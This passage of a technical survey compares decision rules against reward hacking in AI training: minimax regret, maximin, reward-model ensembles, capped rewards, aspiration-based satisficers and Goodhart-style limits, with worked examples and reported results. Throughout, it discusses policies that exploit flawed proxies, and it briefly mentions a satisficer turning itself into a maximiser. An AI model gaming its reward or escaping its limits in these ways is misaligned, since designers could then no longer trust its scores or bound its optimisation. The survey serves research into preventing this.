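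The factor of two between these horizons is not a coincidence. For any two policies and a proxy that only overstates, the higher-scoring policy loses its place when α exceeds

- (lead in score) / (difference in weight) under maximin
- 2 × (lead in score) / (difference in weight) under minimax regret

The error set always includes the case in which the proxy is accurate. In that case, choosing B over C gives up at least 12 points. The more a flaw inflates C's score, the larger this loss appears.

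Minimax regret would be sensible, and maximin would rule out good policies, if most surprising scores were real discoveries and a bad choice were easy to reverse. But searching hard for high scores favours inflated ones, so minimax regret looks like the worse of the two for deciding which policy to deploy.

### When the worst case is the same for everyone

Suppose the designers allow for one more possible true reward, under which all three policies return −20. Maximin no longer distinguishes between the policies, because they all have the same worst case. Neither does robust satisficing once the error set includes that reward, because every policy then misses the target. The new reward doesn't affect minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret under it.

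This happens in real training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive the right reward but learn the wrong goal, because the right and wrong goals lead to the same behavior in almost every training situation. In one task, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to go to the cheese, but it does worse when the cheese is somewhere else.

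A maze is revealing if the two goals lead to different behaviour there. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within ε of the best average return, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in every revealing maze and still count as fully trained, as long as those mazes make up a share of at most ε. Minimax regret limits the shortfall in each maze, not just the average. An ideal agent has zero regret in every maze, so an agent within ε of the minimax-regret optimum falls at most ε short of the best return in any maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it meets later.

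The experiments compared ordinary training on random mazes with training against an adversary, which collects the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. Ordinary training needed about 10% revealing mazes in two of the three tasks, and about 1% in the third, for the agent to learn the right goal. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The strongest version, which could also edit mazes and knew the best achievable return exactly, succeeded in all three tasks at every proportion of revealing mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When that version had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task, where the agent collects keys to open chests.

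Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, with an adversary that looks for the mazes with the lowest return. In the corner task, about 80% of the mazes it collected had the cheese walled off, compared with about 18% in an ordinary sample made up mostly of corner mazes. The agents learned little from these mazes and performed badly even in ordinary ones.

This is good evidence for choosing minimax regret over maximin when the uncertainty is about which situations the agent will face. It transfers poorly to proxy gaming, because the method assumes that the reward is reliable in the revealing mazes. If the reward is flawed, an honest agent would show the largest regret in situations where hacking would raise the score most. The adversary would then collect those situations and train the agent on them.

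### Regret as a guide to what to check

The other main argument for minimax regret concerns uncertainty about the rewards themselves. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the designers know only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. They object that maximin optimises against the worst possible reward even when no policy could do well under it. If a policy's maximum regret is δ, by contrast, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any rewards within the bounds.

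Their more useful idea here is to use regret to choose which questions to ask a person. Each question asks whether some reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of that reward's current range, so either answer halves the range. To choose the reward, the system weights the width of each range by how often the minimax-regret policy, or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, collects that reward. It then asks about the reward with the largest weighted width.

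In 20 small random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, regret-guided questioning found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It left the ranges at 67.8% of their original total width. A strategy that always halved the widest range shrank them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, because it asked about rewards that didn't matter. Regret-guided questions even led to better worst-case returns than the maximin procedures, except at the very start. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the method asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards, while the comparable maximin method asked about 68%.

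The same procedure can be worked through for A, B and C at α = 2.

1. The minimax-regret choice is C, and C also has the widest range, so the first question is whether C is really worth at least 20. If it is, C is certainly the best policy.
2. If it isn't, C's range shrinks to between 0 and 20. C still has the smallest regret, so the next question is whether C is worth at least 10.
3. If the answer is no again, the largest regrets are 9 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C, and the rule switches to B.

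The maximin version weights each range by how often the maximin policy collects the reward. Here it would select only queries about B, and B would remain the maximin choice whatever the answers. The designers would have a safe policy but never learn whether C's high score was real. Minimax regret can therefore be the right rule for choosing what to inspect, even when it gives unverified high scores too much weight to be used for choosing what to deploy.

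All of this depends on someone answering correctly. Regan and Boutilier simulated the answers from a known true reward, but the features that give a sophisticated hack its high proxy score may also fool people who inspect it.

### Caution and deferral

Even where maximin can separate the policies, it often gives up a lot of performance. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes the usual complaint that a robust method may do worse in the vast majority of cases to improve one very unlikely case.

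*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) turns this caution into a safety property. Its idealised agent assigns probabilities to a large set of world models, each of which includes how rewards are produced. The agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. A higher β keeps more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

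Such an agent would avoid anything new, including improvements, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent estimates what the mentor could achieve, and lets the mentor act if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. This second rule addresses the problem of the walled-off cheese, because the agent defers to the mentor when maximin can't rank the options, instead of picking one arbitrarily.

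If the true world is among the agent's models and the mentor's true policy is among those it considers, they prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, β can be set high enough that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody has described the event.

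The last guarantee would cover a hack that has never occurred, but not one the mentor has already used. The mentor also serves the same purpose as the acceptable level in robust satisficing, because the agent acts alone only when its guaranteed value compares well with what it expects from trusted behaviour. Nobody can build the agent as specified, since exact reasoning over so many models is intractable.

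### Worst cases from several reward models

For language models, researchers usually replace the error set with an ensemble of reward models, each of which gives a score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for the true reward and supplied the training labels, and in some runs they reversed 25% of those labels. They compared the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

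With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, using the average score caused the true reward to decline when the labels were noisy, but using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty never did. Ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

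Taking the lowest score for each answer separately is more cautious than maximin over the five reward models. Suppose one model scores two answers 10 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 10. A policy that gives each answer half the time averages 6 under either model, so its worst case across the two is also 6. If each answer is instead given its lowest score, the same policy averages 2.

This may partly explain why Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the minimum inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus a standard deviation. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separate pretraining runs. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but on two of the three tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed pretraining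 runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models is expensive.

Versions that need less computation soon followed. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys ensembles that share one network between several scoring heads, and ensembles that average the parameters of several models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents AdvPO, a method that estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining, ensemble members that share a network probably also share more of their errors.

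### Softening the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that a pure worst case is too conservative and depends too heavily on getting the error set right. They maximise a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case returns:

λ · (return under the most confident estimate) + (1 − λ) · (lowest return over the set)

For the error sets used with A, B and C, the mixture simplifies to J(π; R̂) − (1 − λ) · α · W(π), which is maximin at a smaller horizon. With α = 2 and λ = 0.4, the effective horizon is 1.2, and the rule picks C. It picks B only if λ is below 0.25. So the compromise adds no new kind of protection, and designers could get the same policy by using maximin and assuming less error.

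Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a five-head reward model. After 800 steps, average accuracy on standard benchmarks was higher than with ordinary training, by 2.42% at λ = 0.4 and by 2.03% at λ = 0.6. In a separate comparison, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks measure general ability, so these results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

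Another of their experiments suggests that taking the minimum may help partly because it varies less than a single score, so the model changes less. When they replaced the rewards with random numbers, performance fell most with the raw numbers, less with the minimum of several, and least with a constant reward, which gives the model nothing to learn from.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply caution to each answer separately. In the training method they start from, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A flaw in the reward model does damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. For each answer, they compute the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would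 move it to the other side:

radius = |score − group average| / (distance of the answer's internal features from the group's average features)

An answer's radius is very close to info-gap robustness. It is a margin divided by a sensitivity, with the group average as the target. The SignCert-PO method gives less weight to answers with a small radius and reverses the update for those with the smallest radii.

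They argue that an ordinary worst case over the whole reward model can't do this, because its correction doesn't depend on how reliable each answer's ranking is. The table gives each trained model's win rate against human-written references, as judged by a stronger model. TL;DR is a summarisation task, and AlpacaFarm tests how well models follow general instructions.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
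|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| No added protection | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| BSPO (modified reward model) | 40.4 | **78.3** | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO (worst case around one model) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | **60.0** | 66.0 | **91.2** | **48.6** |

SignCert-PO did best in three of these four settings and in two others that the table leaves out. The ensemble did worse than no protection in all three summarisation columns, a much less favourable result than Coste and colleagues reported. But it had only three members, and Ono and colleagues made each one smaller to keep the total size comparable. They also chose every method's settings using the stronger judge's verdicts, which designers wouldn't have if that judge stood for the true reward.

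SignCert-PO did not remove the need for a KL penalty, since its true reward also collapsed when the penalty was very small. Its target, the group's average score, also changes with the policy. If most of a group's answers are hacks with inflated scores, they raise the average, and an honest answer can score clearly below it and have a large radius.

### Counting members instead of taking the lowest score

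A satisficing rule with a fixed target τ could also use an ensemble, ranking answers by the share of members that score them at least τ. None of the experiments above tested this rule. The invented scores below show how it differs from the other rules when τ = 5.

| Answer | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest score | Largest regret | Share at or above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | **4** | 16 | 0% |
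| Good | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 13 | **80%** |
| Hack | 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | **8** | 0 | **7** | 40% |

The mean and minimax regret both pick the hack because two members overrate it enormously. Maximin, which compares answers by their lowest scores, rejects the hack but also rejects the good answer, because one member scores it low. The count of members whose scores reach the target favors the good answer. It ignores how far a score exceeds the target, so a member that overrates the hack adds only one to the hack's count, however large the error.

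The count also doesn't measure how far a score is below the target. If the dissenting member had scored the good answer −1,000 because it had detected something dangerous, the count would still be 80%. Judging answers by their lowest score is better when a single failure could be catastrophic.

Requiring the lowest score to reach τ is the same as requiring every member to approve. Suppose each member independently approves a hack with probability 0.2 and a good answer with probability 0.8. The table compares requiring approval from all five members with requiring it from at least four.

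| Requirement | Good answers that pass | Hacks that pass | Chance that at least one of 500 hacks passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 33% | 0.03% | 15% |
| At least four | 74% | 0.67% | 97% |

With only a few candidate answers, the count is clearly more useful because it passes more than twice as many good ones and very few hacks. In a wide search, however, the small difference in the hack column matters most. A designer who expects heavy optimisation therefore has reason to require unanimity or use a larger ensemble.

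Both rules need the reward models in the ensemble to score on a common scale, which models trained on comparisons lack by default. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each model to keep its scores centred near zero, which makes them comparable. But a score of zero then means that a response is roughly average for the prompt, which doesn't show that it is good enough.

Neither rule helps against errors common to all the members. If a hack scores 9 with every member, it has the highest minimum in the example and a share of 100%. Even if only 1% of hacks exploit such an error, a wide search will almost certainly find one, under either rule and with any number of members.

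Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind even in their most varied ensembles. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models had learned the same mistaken associations because they were trained on the same preference data. An ensemble's disagreement measures how much the training data leave open, so it does not reveal errors that all the models learn from those data.

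## Stopping at an acceptable level, and where to set it

An error shared by every reward model in an ensemble can raise a hack's score above any acceptable level τ. How often the system then chooses the hack depends on what the designers mean by "good enough". They could accept any policy that scores at least τ, look for the policy that reaches τ most robustly, or have the system aim for exactly τ. The table compares these three rules for policies A, B and C, which score 5, 8 and 20 on the proxy, when τ is 6 and the system may mix policies.

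| Instruction | Permitted choices at τ = 6 | Largest share of C, the suspected hack |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything that reaches τ | Any mixture that averages 6 or more | 100% |
| Maximise info-gap robustness at τ | C alone | 100% |
| Minimise fragility at τ | Two-thirds A, one-third B | 0% |
| Aim for τ exactly | Any mixture that averages 6 | 6.7% |

Accepting any policy that scores above a threshold τ still permits maximising, because the highest-scoring policy also passes. Maximising robustness is still optimisation, and a higher score always increases robustness.

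Aiming for an average of τ limits C's share because C pulls the average up. If the lowest available score is m, a policy that scores s can make up at most (τ − m)/(s − m) of the mixture, which is 1/15 for C. The more a flaw inflates a score, the less often the system can choose the policy that exploits it. This limit follows from arithmetic and is not a published result on reward hacking. It does little against a hack whose score is only slightly inflated. In Gans's chatbot example, where the fair, good and hacked outputs score 0.48, 0.62 and 0.64, a system that aims for an average of 0.62 could choose the hack 87.5% of the time.

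### Passing a target forward through time

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and several colleagues call such a target an aspiration. In their project, SatisfIA, they worry that nobody may be able to write down an objective that is safe to maximise, so they give agents constraints to satisfy instead, such as an expected total to reach but not exceed.

In a task with many steps, the agent has to update the target as it goes. For a single measure, the basic algorithm works as follows:

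1. For each situation and action, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible.
2. It picks an action whose range contains the current target, or mixes an action that would overshoot with one that would undershoot, so that the average is right.
3. When it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's range.

Suppose the target is 7 points, and an action is equally likely to lead to a situation where the agent can still collect 4 to 20 points or to one where it can collect 0 to 4. Averaging the two gives the action a range of 2 to 12, and 7 is halfway along it. The agent's new target is therefore halfway along the range of whichever situation it reaches, which is 12 in the good one and 2 in the bad one, so the average is still 7.

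The expected total equals the target if the agent's model of the world is correct, the target is feasible at the start, and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the last step, using the fact that both the mixing and the rescaling preserve the average.

An average alone is a weak requirement, because an agent could meet it by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising throughout. In the group's example, an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial global temperature randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm avoids this by choosing intermediate actions where it can.

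*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to several measures at once. The designers specify a convex set of acceptable averages, such as ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. At each step, the agent picks one action freely and mixes it with corrective actions that keep the averages in the set. It gives the freely chosen action as much probability as this allows. The method doesn't need to search through whole policies, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

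A target of "at least τ" is a special case in which the acceptable range runs up to the maximum. Dima and colleagues point out that with such a target, their agent may begin as a satisficer but later rule out maximising, because the acceptable range can shrink as the agent proceeds.

None of this protects against a flawed measure. The guarantee applies to the average of whatever the designers measure, so an agent can hit the target exactly by gaming the measure.

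### Tests with Q-learning

The planning algorithm requires a model of the world. In an earlier two-month project, an intern in Heitzig's group modified Q-learning and its neural-network version to try to build agents that learn from experience. The tests used two small grid worlds and a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with noisy rewards.

The simplest agents always aimed for a value a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. In the bandit task, the return rose in proportion to that fraction, but in a boat-racing grid it rose roughly with the fraction's square. Designers therefore couldn't tell in advance which fraction would give the return they wanted.

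Rescaling the target at each step should have solved this, but it was unstable. Ordinary Q-learning works as long as it ranks the best action first, even if its value estimates are far off. Rescaling needs accurate estimates, which the agent doesn't have early in training. Subtracting each reward from the remaining target was more stable, though it can leave the agent with a target it can no longer reach.

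In the bandit task, agents began each episode by maximising, which the design was meant to prevent, and overshot the target. Later in training they learned to avoid rewards near the end of the episode, which brought the average down to the target.

SatisfIA attributed such problems more to the learning algorithms than to the idea of aspirations. It switched to planning with a known model, which worked much better, but in spring 2024 it still described the work as exploratory and without clear conclusions. Dima and colleagues report that later preliminary experiments with one measure suggest learning is viable.

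### Extreme steps towards a modest target

An agent with a modest target won't necessarily behave modestly. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI system has to make a fixed number of paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep using resources to recount them. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that if a satisficer can modify itself, one easy way for it to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser.

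The paperclip objection is correct for an agent that maximises the *probability* of reaching τ, because some further precaution can always raise that probability, for example from 99% to 99.9%. It also applies to info-gap robustness. At τ = 6, a version of B that scored 80 instead of 8 would have a robustness of 37 instead of 1, so the rule rewards a score far above what the designers asked for. The fragility rule does not, because it does not depend on the margin above τ.

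An agent that aims for an *expected* total of τ has no reason to take extra precautions. Once the expected total is τ, more certainty doesn't help, and a higher expected total would miss the target. But the agent also has no reason to avoid extreme steps, since some of the many policies with an expected total of τ are extreme.

Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to apply safety criteria. One is closeness to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. Another is disordering potential, their measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it tried. A third is low variance in the total, although this partly restores the agent's incentive to make sure it hits the target.

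They advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, since that could have unintended consequences too. Their agent instead chooses actions at random, giving higher probability to those that look safer. They also suggest that choosing randomly among adequate actions itself improves safety, because a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. That argument is plausible only if most adequate actions are harmless, which is why quantilizers sample from trusted behaviour.

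The reply is incomplete, as SatisfIA acknowledges, because an agent that doesn't maximise anything itself might still cause another system to maximise something. The project treats a rule against this as outside its scope for now.

### Thresholds for a chatbot's secondary goals

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies satisficing to only some of a chatbot's goals. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one score, such as helpfulness, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Other scores, such as harmlessness, only have to reach a threshold on average.

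The method gives each secondary score a weight that depends on how hard its threshold is to meet. If the chatbot's answers already meet the harmlessness threshold, that weight is zero, so the method does not reward a higher harmlessness score, whether it comes from refusing more questions or from exploiting the harmlessness model. The primary score, helpfulness, has no such limit, so the search would still favor answers that exploit a flaw in the helpfulness model.

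The researchers used data to set the harmlessness threshold. They generated 20 answers to each test prompt, sorted them into six groups by harmlessness score and had GPT-4 judge them. More than 90% of answers that scored at least −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, were harmless. As the researchers raised the threshold, GPT-4's preference for the answers' harmlessness rose slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. With the threshold at −12, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted sum of both scores.

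This supports the idea that raising a secondary score further is often not worth the trade-off. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the 90% figure describes answers from an ordinary model. A system that searches the passing answers for the most helpful one doesn't sample them in their usual proportions, so the harmful 10% could make up much more than 10% of its choices.

### Capped and saturating rewards

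Designers can also cap the reward during training, so that scoring above the cap adds no reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. With the raw reward, the score kept rising while answer quality collapsed. A fixed cap reduced the problem, and a lower cap helped more. Raising the KL penalty tenfold had a similar effect.

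Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses a curve that flattens gradually:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − score of a reference answer))

This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98, so a flaw that adds another 16 points raises the result by less than 0.02. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a lead of zero always means that either answer is equally likely to be preferred. Designers could therefore express a target as "preferred to the reference answer nine times out of ten", which is a lead of 2.2 points.

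The table gives results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to a band around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
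| Log-sigmoid centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | **70.8%** | **5.06** |

The clipped reward probably failed because its ceiling rises with the average score, which goes up as the model learns to game the score. A target that follows the policy's own scores gives little protection for the same reason. The rescaled reward also uses running statistics, but it can never exceed 1.

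PAR may work for reasons besides reducing gaming. Very large rewards destabilise the critic, a second network that predicts future reward. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with a training method that has no critic, which suggests that stability accounts for part of the improvement.

### A cap together with a KL penalty

A cap alone leaves the system free to choose any output above it, including a hack. A KL penalty removes this freedom. The following derivation is unpublished and assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which for a reward capped at τ is

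π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp( min(R̂(a), τ) / β )

As the penalty weight β approaches zero, outputs that score below the cap τ disappear, and the rest keep their proportions under the reference policy. The result is the reference policy conditioned on scoring at least τ, which was the info-gap choice when designers limit the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. Designers can therefore approximate robust satisficing with standard training tools.

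The next table gives the average true acceptability in Gans's example, where the reference policy has 0.743.

| Penalty weight β | No cap | Cap at 0.63 | Cap at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.850 | 0.868 | **0.880** |
| 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.784 | **0.880** |
| 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.401 | **0.880** |

With the cap at 0.6, the good output and the hack earn the same reward, and the size of the penalty hardly matters. With the cap at 0.63, the hack earns 0.01 more than the good output, an advantage that a moderate penalty outweighs but a weak one doesn't. If a flaw raised the hack's score to 10, both capped columns would stay the same, and every value in the uncapped column would fall to 0.400. At β = 0 the protection disappears, because every output above the cap is then equally good and nothing favours ordinary proportions.

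### Finding the point where quality turns down

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this turning point in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model played the part of the true reward, and they trained smaller ones on its labels to act as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the true reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the results:

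best-of-N: true gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger proxies held up better.

The best-of-N curve is a parabola with its peak at d = a/2b. Stopping at half that distance gives 75% of the largest possible gain. Going twice as far as the peak gives no gain, and going further does harm. Designers who are unsure where the peak is therefore lose little by stopping early.

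Ted Moskovitz and colleagues turned this into a training rule in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They studied rewards made of several component scores, estimated the level of each score beyond which quality falls, and trained the model to stay within those levels. They found that the levels depend on how the component scores correlate, so designers can't safely set the target for one score without considering the others. They also developed a version that searches for the levels during a single training run, but it needs an evaluation of true quality to guide the search.

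The HedgeTune algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* has the same requirement. It finds the setting that maximizes the true reward for best-of-N and two related methods. It needs proxy scores and true scores for a sample of answers, but not access to the language model's probabilities.

Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training with PAR when the training reward levels off, because the win rate was still high around that point. This rule requires no true scores, but the evidence for it comes from small models. A hack that appeared early in training would also make the reward level off, so the rule can't rule one out.

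### Setting τ from graded outputs

A target that is too high does more damage than one that is too low, and an example shows why. Suppose the true values of ordinary outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores them correctly, except that a flaw adds 10 to the score of one output in 1,000, whatever its true value. The system draws ordinary outputs until one scores at least τ.

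| Target τ | Ordinary outputs that pass | Flawed share of those | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 |
| 2.5 | 0.7% | 14% | **2.43** |
| 3 | 0.2% | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97% | 0.13 |

The best target is about 2.45. A target one point lower gives an average true value of 1.87, and a target one point higher gives 0.81. This assumes that flawed outputs are no worse than ordinary ones. If each were worth −10, the best target would drop to about 1.9.

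The table also suggests that experts should grade outputs that pass a target rather than ordinary outputs. A sample of 100 outputs that pass a target of 2 has about a 99% chance of including a flawed one, compared with less than 10% for 100 ordinary outputs. The system would have to draw about 4,200 outputs to find those 100, but drawing takes little effort compared with expert grading. Designers could start with a low target, grade a sample of what passes, raise the target a little, and stop when the grades no longer improve.

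This procedure depends on experts recognising flawed outputs. The system must also choose among passing outputs in the same proportions as when the experts graded them. The designers have to repeat the grading whenever the reference policy or the reward model changes.

If the target is too low, the system gives up value. At τ = 1 in the example, it loses more than a third of the available gain. It may also accept poor work, so a low target isn't safe where mediocre performance is dangerous.

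If the target is too high, most outputs that pass are ones the proxy overrates. The same thing happened when a target of 6 led the info-gap rule to choose C.

**If the target is out of reach**, info-gap gives every policy zero robustness and the fragility rule gives every policy infinite fragility, so neither can rank them. A cap above every attainable score has no effect, so the agent is an ordinary maximiser. An aspiration-based agent that moves an infeasible target to the nearest feasible value also becomes a maximiser.

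A system that keeps drawing until something passes is particularly risky, because if honest outputs can't reach the target, it will keep going until it finds a hack. In Gans's example with τ = 0.63, only the hack passes, and the system finds it after 50 draws on average. With a limit of ten draws, it would find the hack 18% of the time and otherwise stop without an answer. At τ = 0.6, the same limit would leave it without an answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. A low pass rate is therefore a useful warning, and designers could have the system hand over to a person when it reaches the limit.

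### How much a proxy must convey

If designers could write a good enough proxy, they wouldn't need to stop at all. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about the true reward such a proxy would need. Their bound has the form

bits required ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ u)

Here v is the lowest safe value, and u is slightly above the value that results from maximising an arbitrary objective, both on a scale from 0 to 1. D measures the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability u. D grows as good results become rarer under arbitrary objectives. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. When p is small, designers can't know which outcomes will be within reach, so the proxy has to rank a huge number of them correctly.

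The size of the bound depends heavily on these inputs. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. A second version allows outcomes to fall into groups of equal value, but people's preferences probably have much more structure.

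Their other main theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from a safe baseline)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the system follows the baseline, and at very high λ it maximises the proxy. With a suitable proxy, some λ in between beats the baseline. If that proxy also carries fewer bits than safety requires, maximising it fully is catastrophic, so the intermediate λ beats both extremes.

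A very small λ changes the baseline in almost the same way as the reweighting policy does, making each action more or less common in proportion to its proxy score. Any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on ordinary behaviour is therefore worth optimising a little, but the correlation doesn't show where to stop.

### Limits when nobody can locate the turning point

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can find the turning point in advance. They rely on other researchers' mathematical work on the proxy's error (the proxy's value minus the true value). More optimisation keeps helping if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, but if they are more common, it eventually becomes useless or harmful. In the bell-curve example, the flaw that added 10 points had this effect even though it affected only one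 output in 1,000.

Designers can't check which case they are in, because they would have to know the true reward at the extremes. Maier and colleagues therefore want designers to limit optimisation, with a safety margin, by either stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

Maier and colleagues make a sound case for caution, but it complicates their own proposal, because nobody can confirm that a limit lies safely before the turning point without knowing where that point is. Gao and colleagues could locate it on their curves only because a second model supplied the true reward. Designers of a real system would instead have to grade its behaviour as they increase the optimisation pressure, which works only if early harm is visible and reversible. Maier and colleagues also treat harmful over-optimisation as the plausible default, which goes beyond the mathematical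 results, since those hold for specific families of distributions.

Even near-perfect proxies can have this problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that tests have shown to be within a tolerance t of the true value in all but a share f of cases. In their continuous model of the world, however small t and f are, some such proxy leads to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimisation. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the true value function, so that the proxy is highest exactly where the true value is lowest. They note that this proxy is unnatural, and that the theorem shows only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

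Stopping at an acceptable level removes most of this danger if the test cases come from the reference policy. Suppose the system samples ordinary actions that score at least τ, and that a share q of ordinary actions does so. The chance of landing on a badly misjudged case is then at most f/q, so with values between 0 and 1 the average true value is at least

(1 − f/q) · (τ − t)

This bound is derived here by the same reasoning as Everitt and colleagues' bound for corrupt states. With t = 0.05, f = 0.001, τ = 0.8 and q = 0.2, it comes to 0.746. A maximiser with the same proxy could end up at zero.

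How often a satisficing system causes harm depends on the reference policy it samples from. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches. The proxy is right about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash, so a maximiser always picks that one. Suppose the target admits the crash and the two best settings. A system that sampled all four settings equally and accepted only those that reached the target would cause a crash a third of the time. If the reference policy were instead an experienced signaller who made the fatal setting once in 100,000 decisions, and three-quarters of the signaller's decisions reached the target, the system would cause a crash about once in 75,000 decisions.
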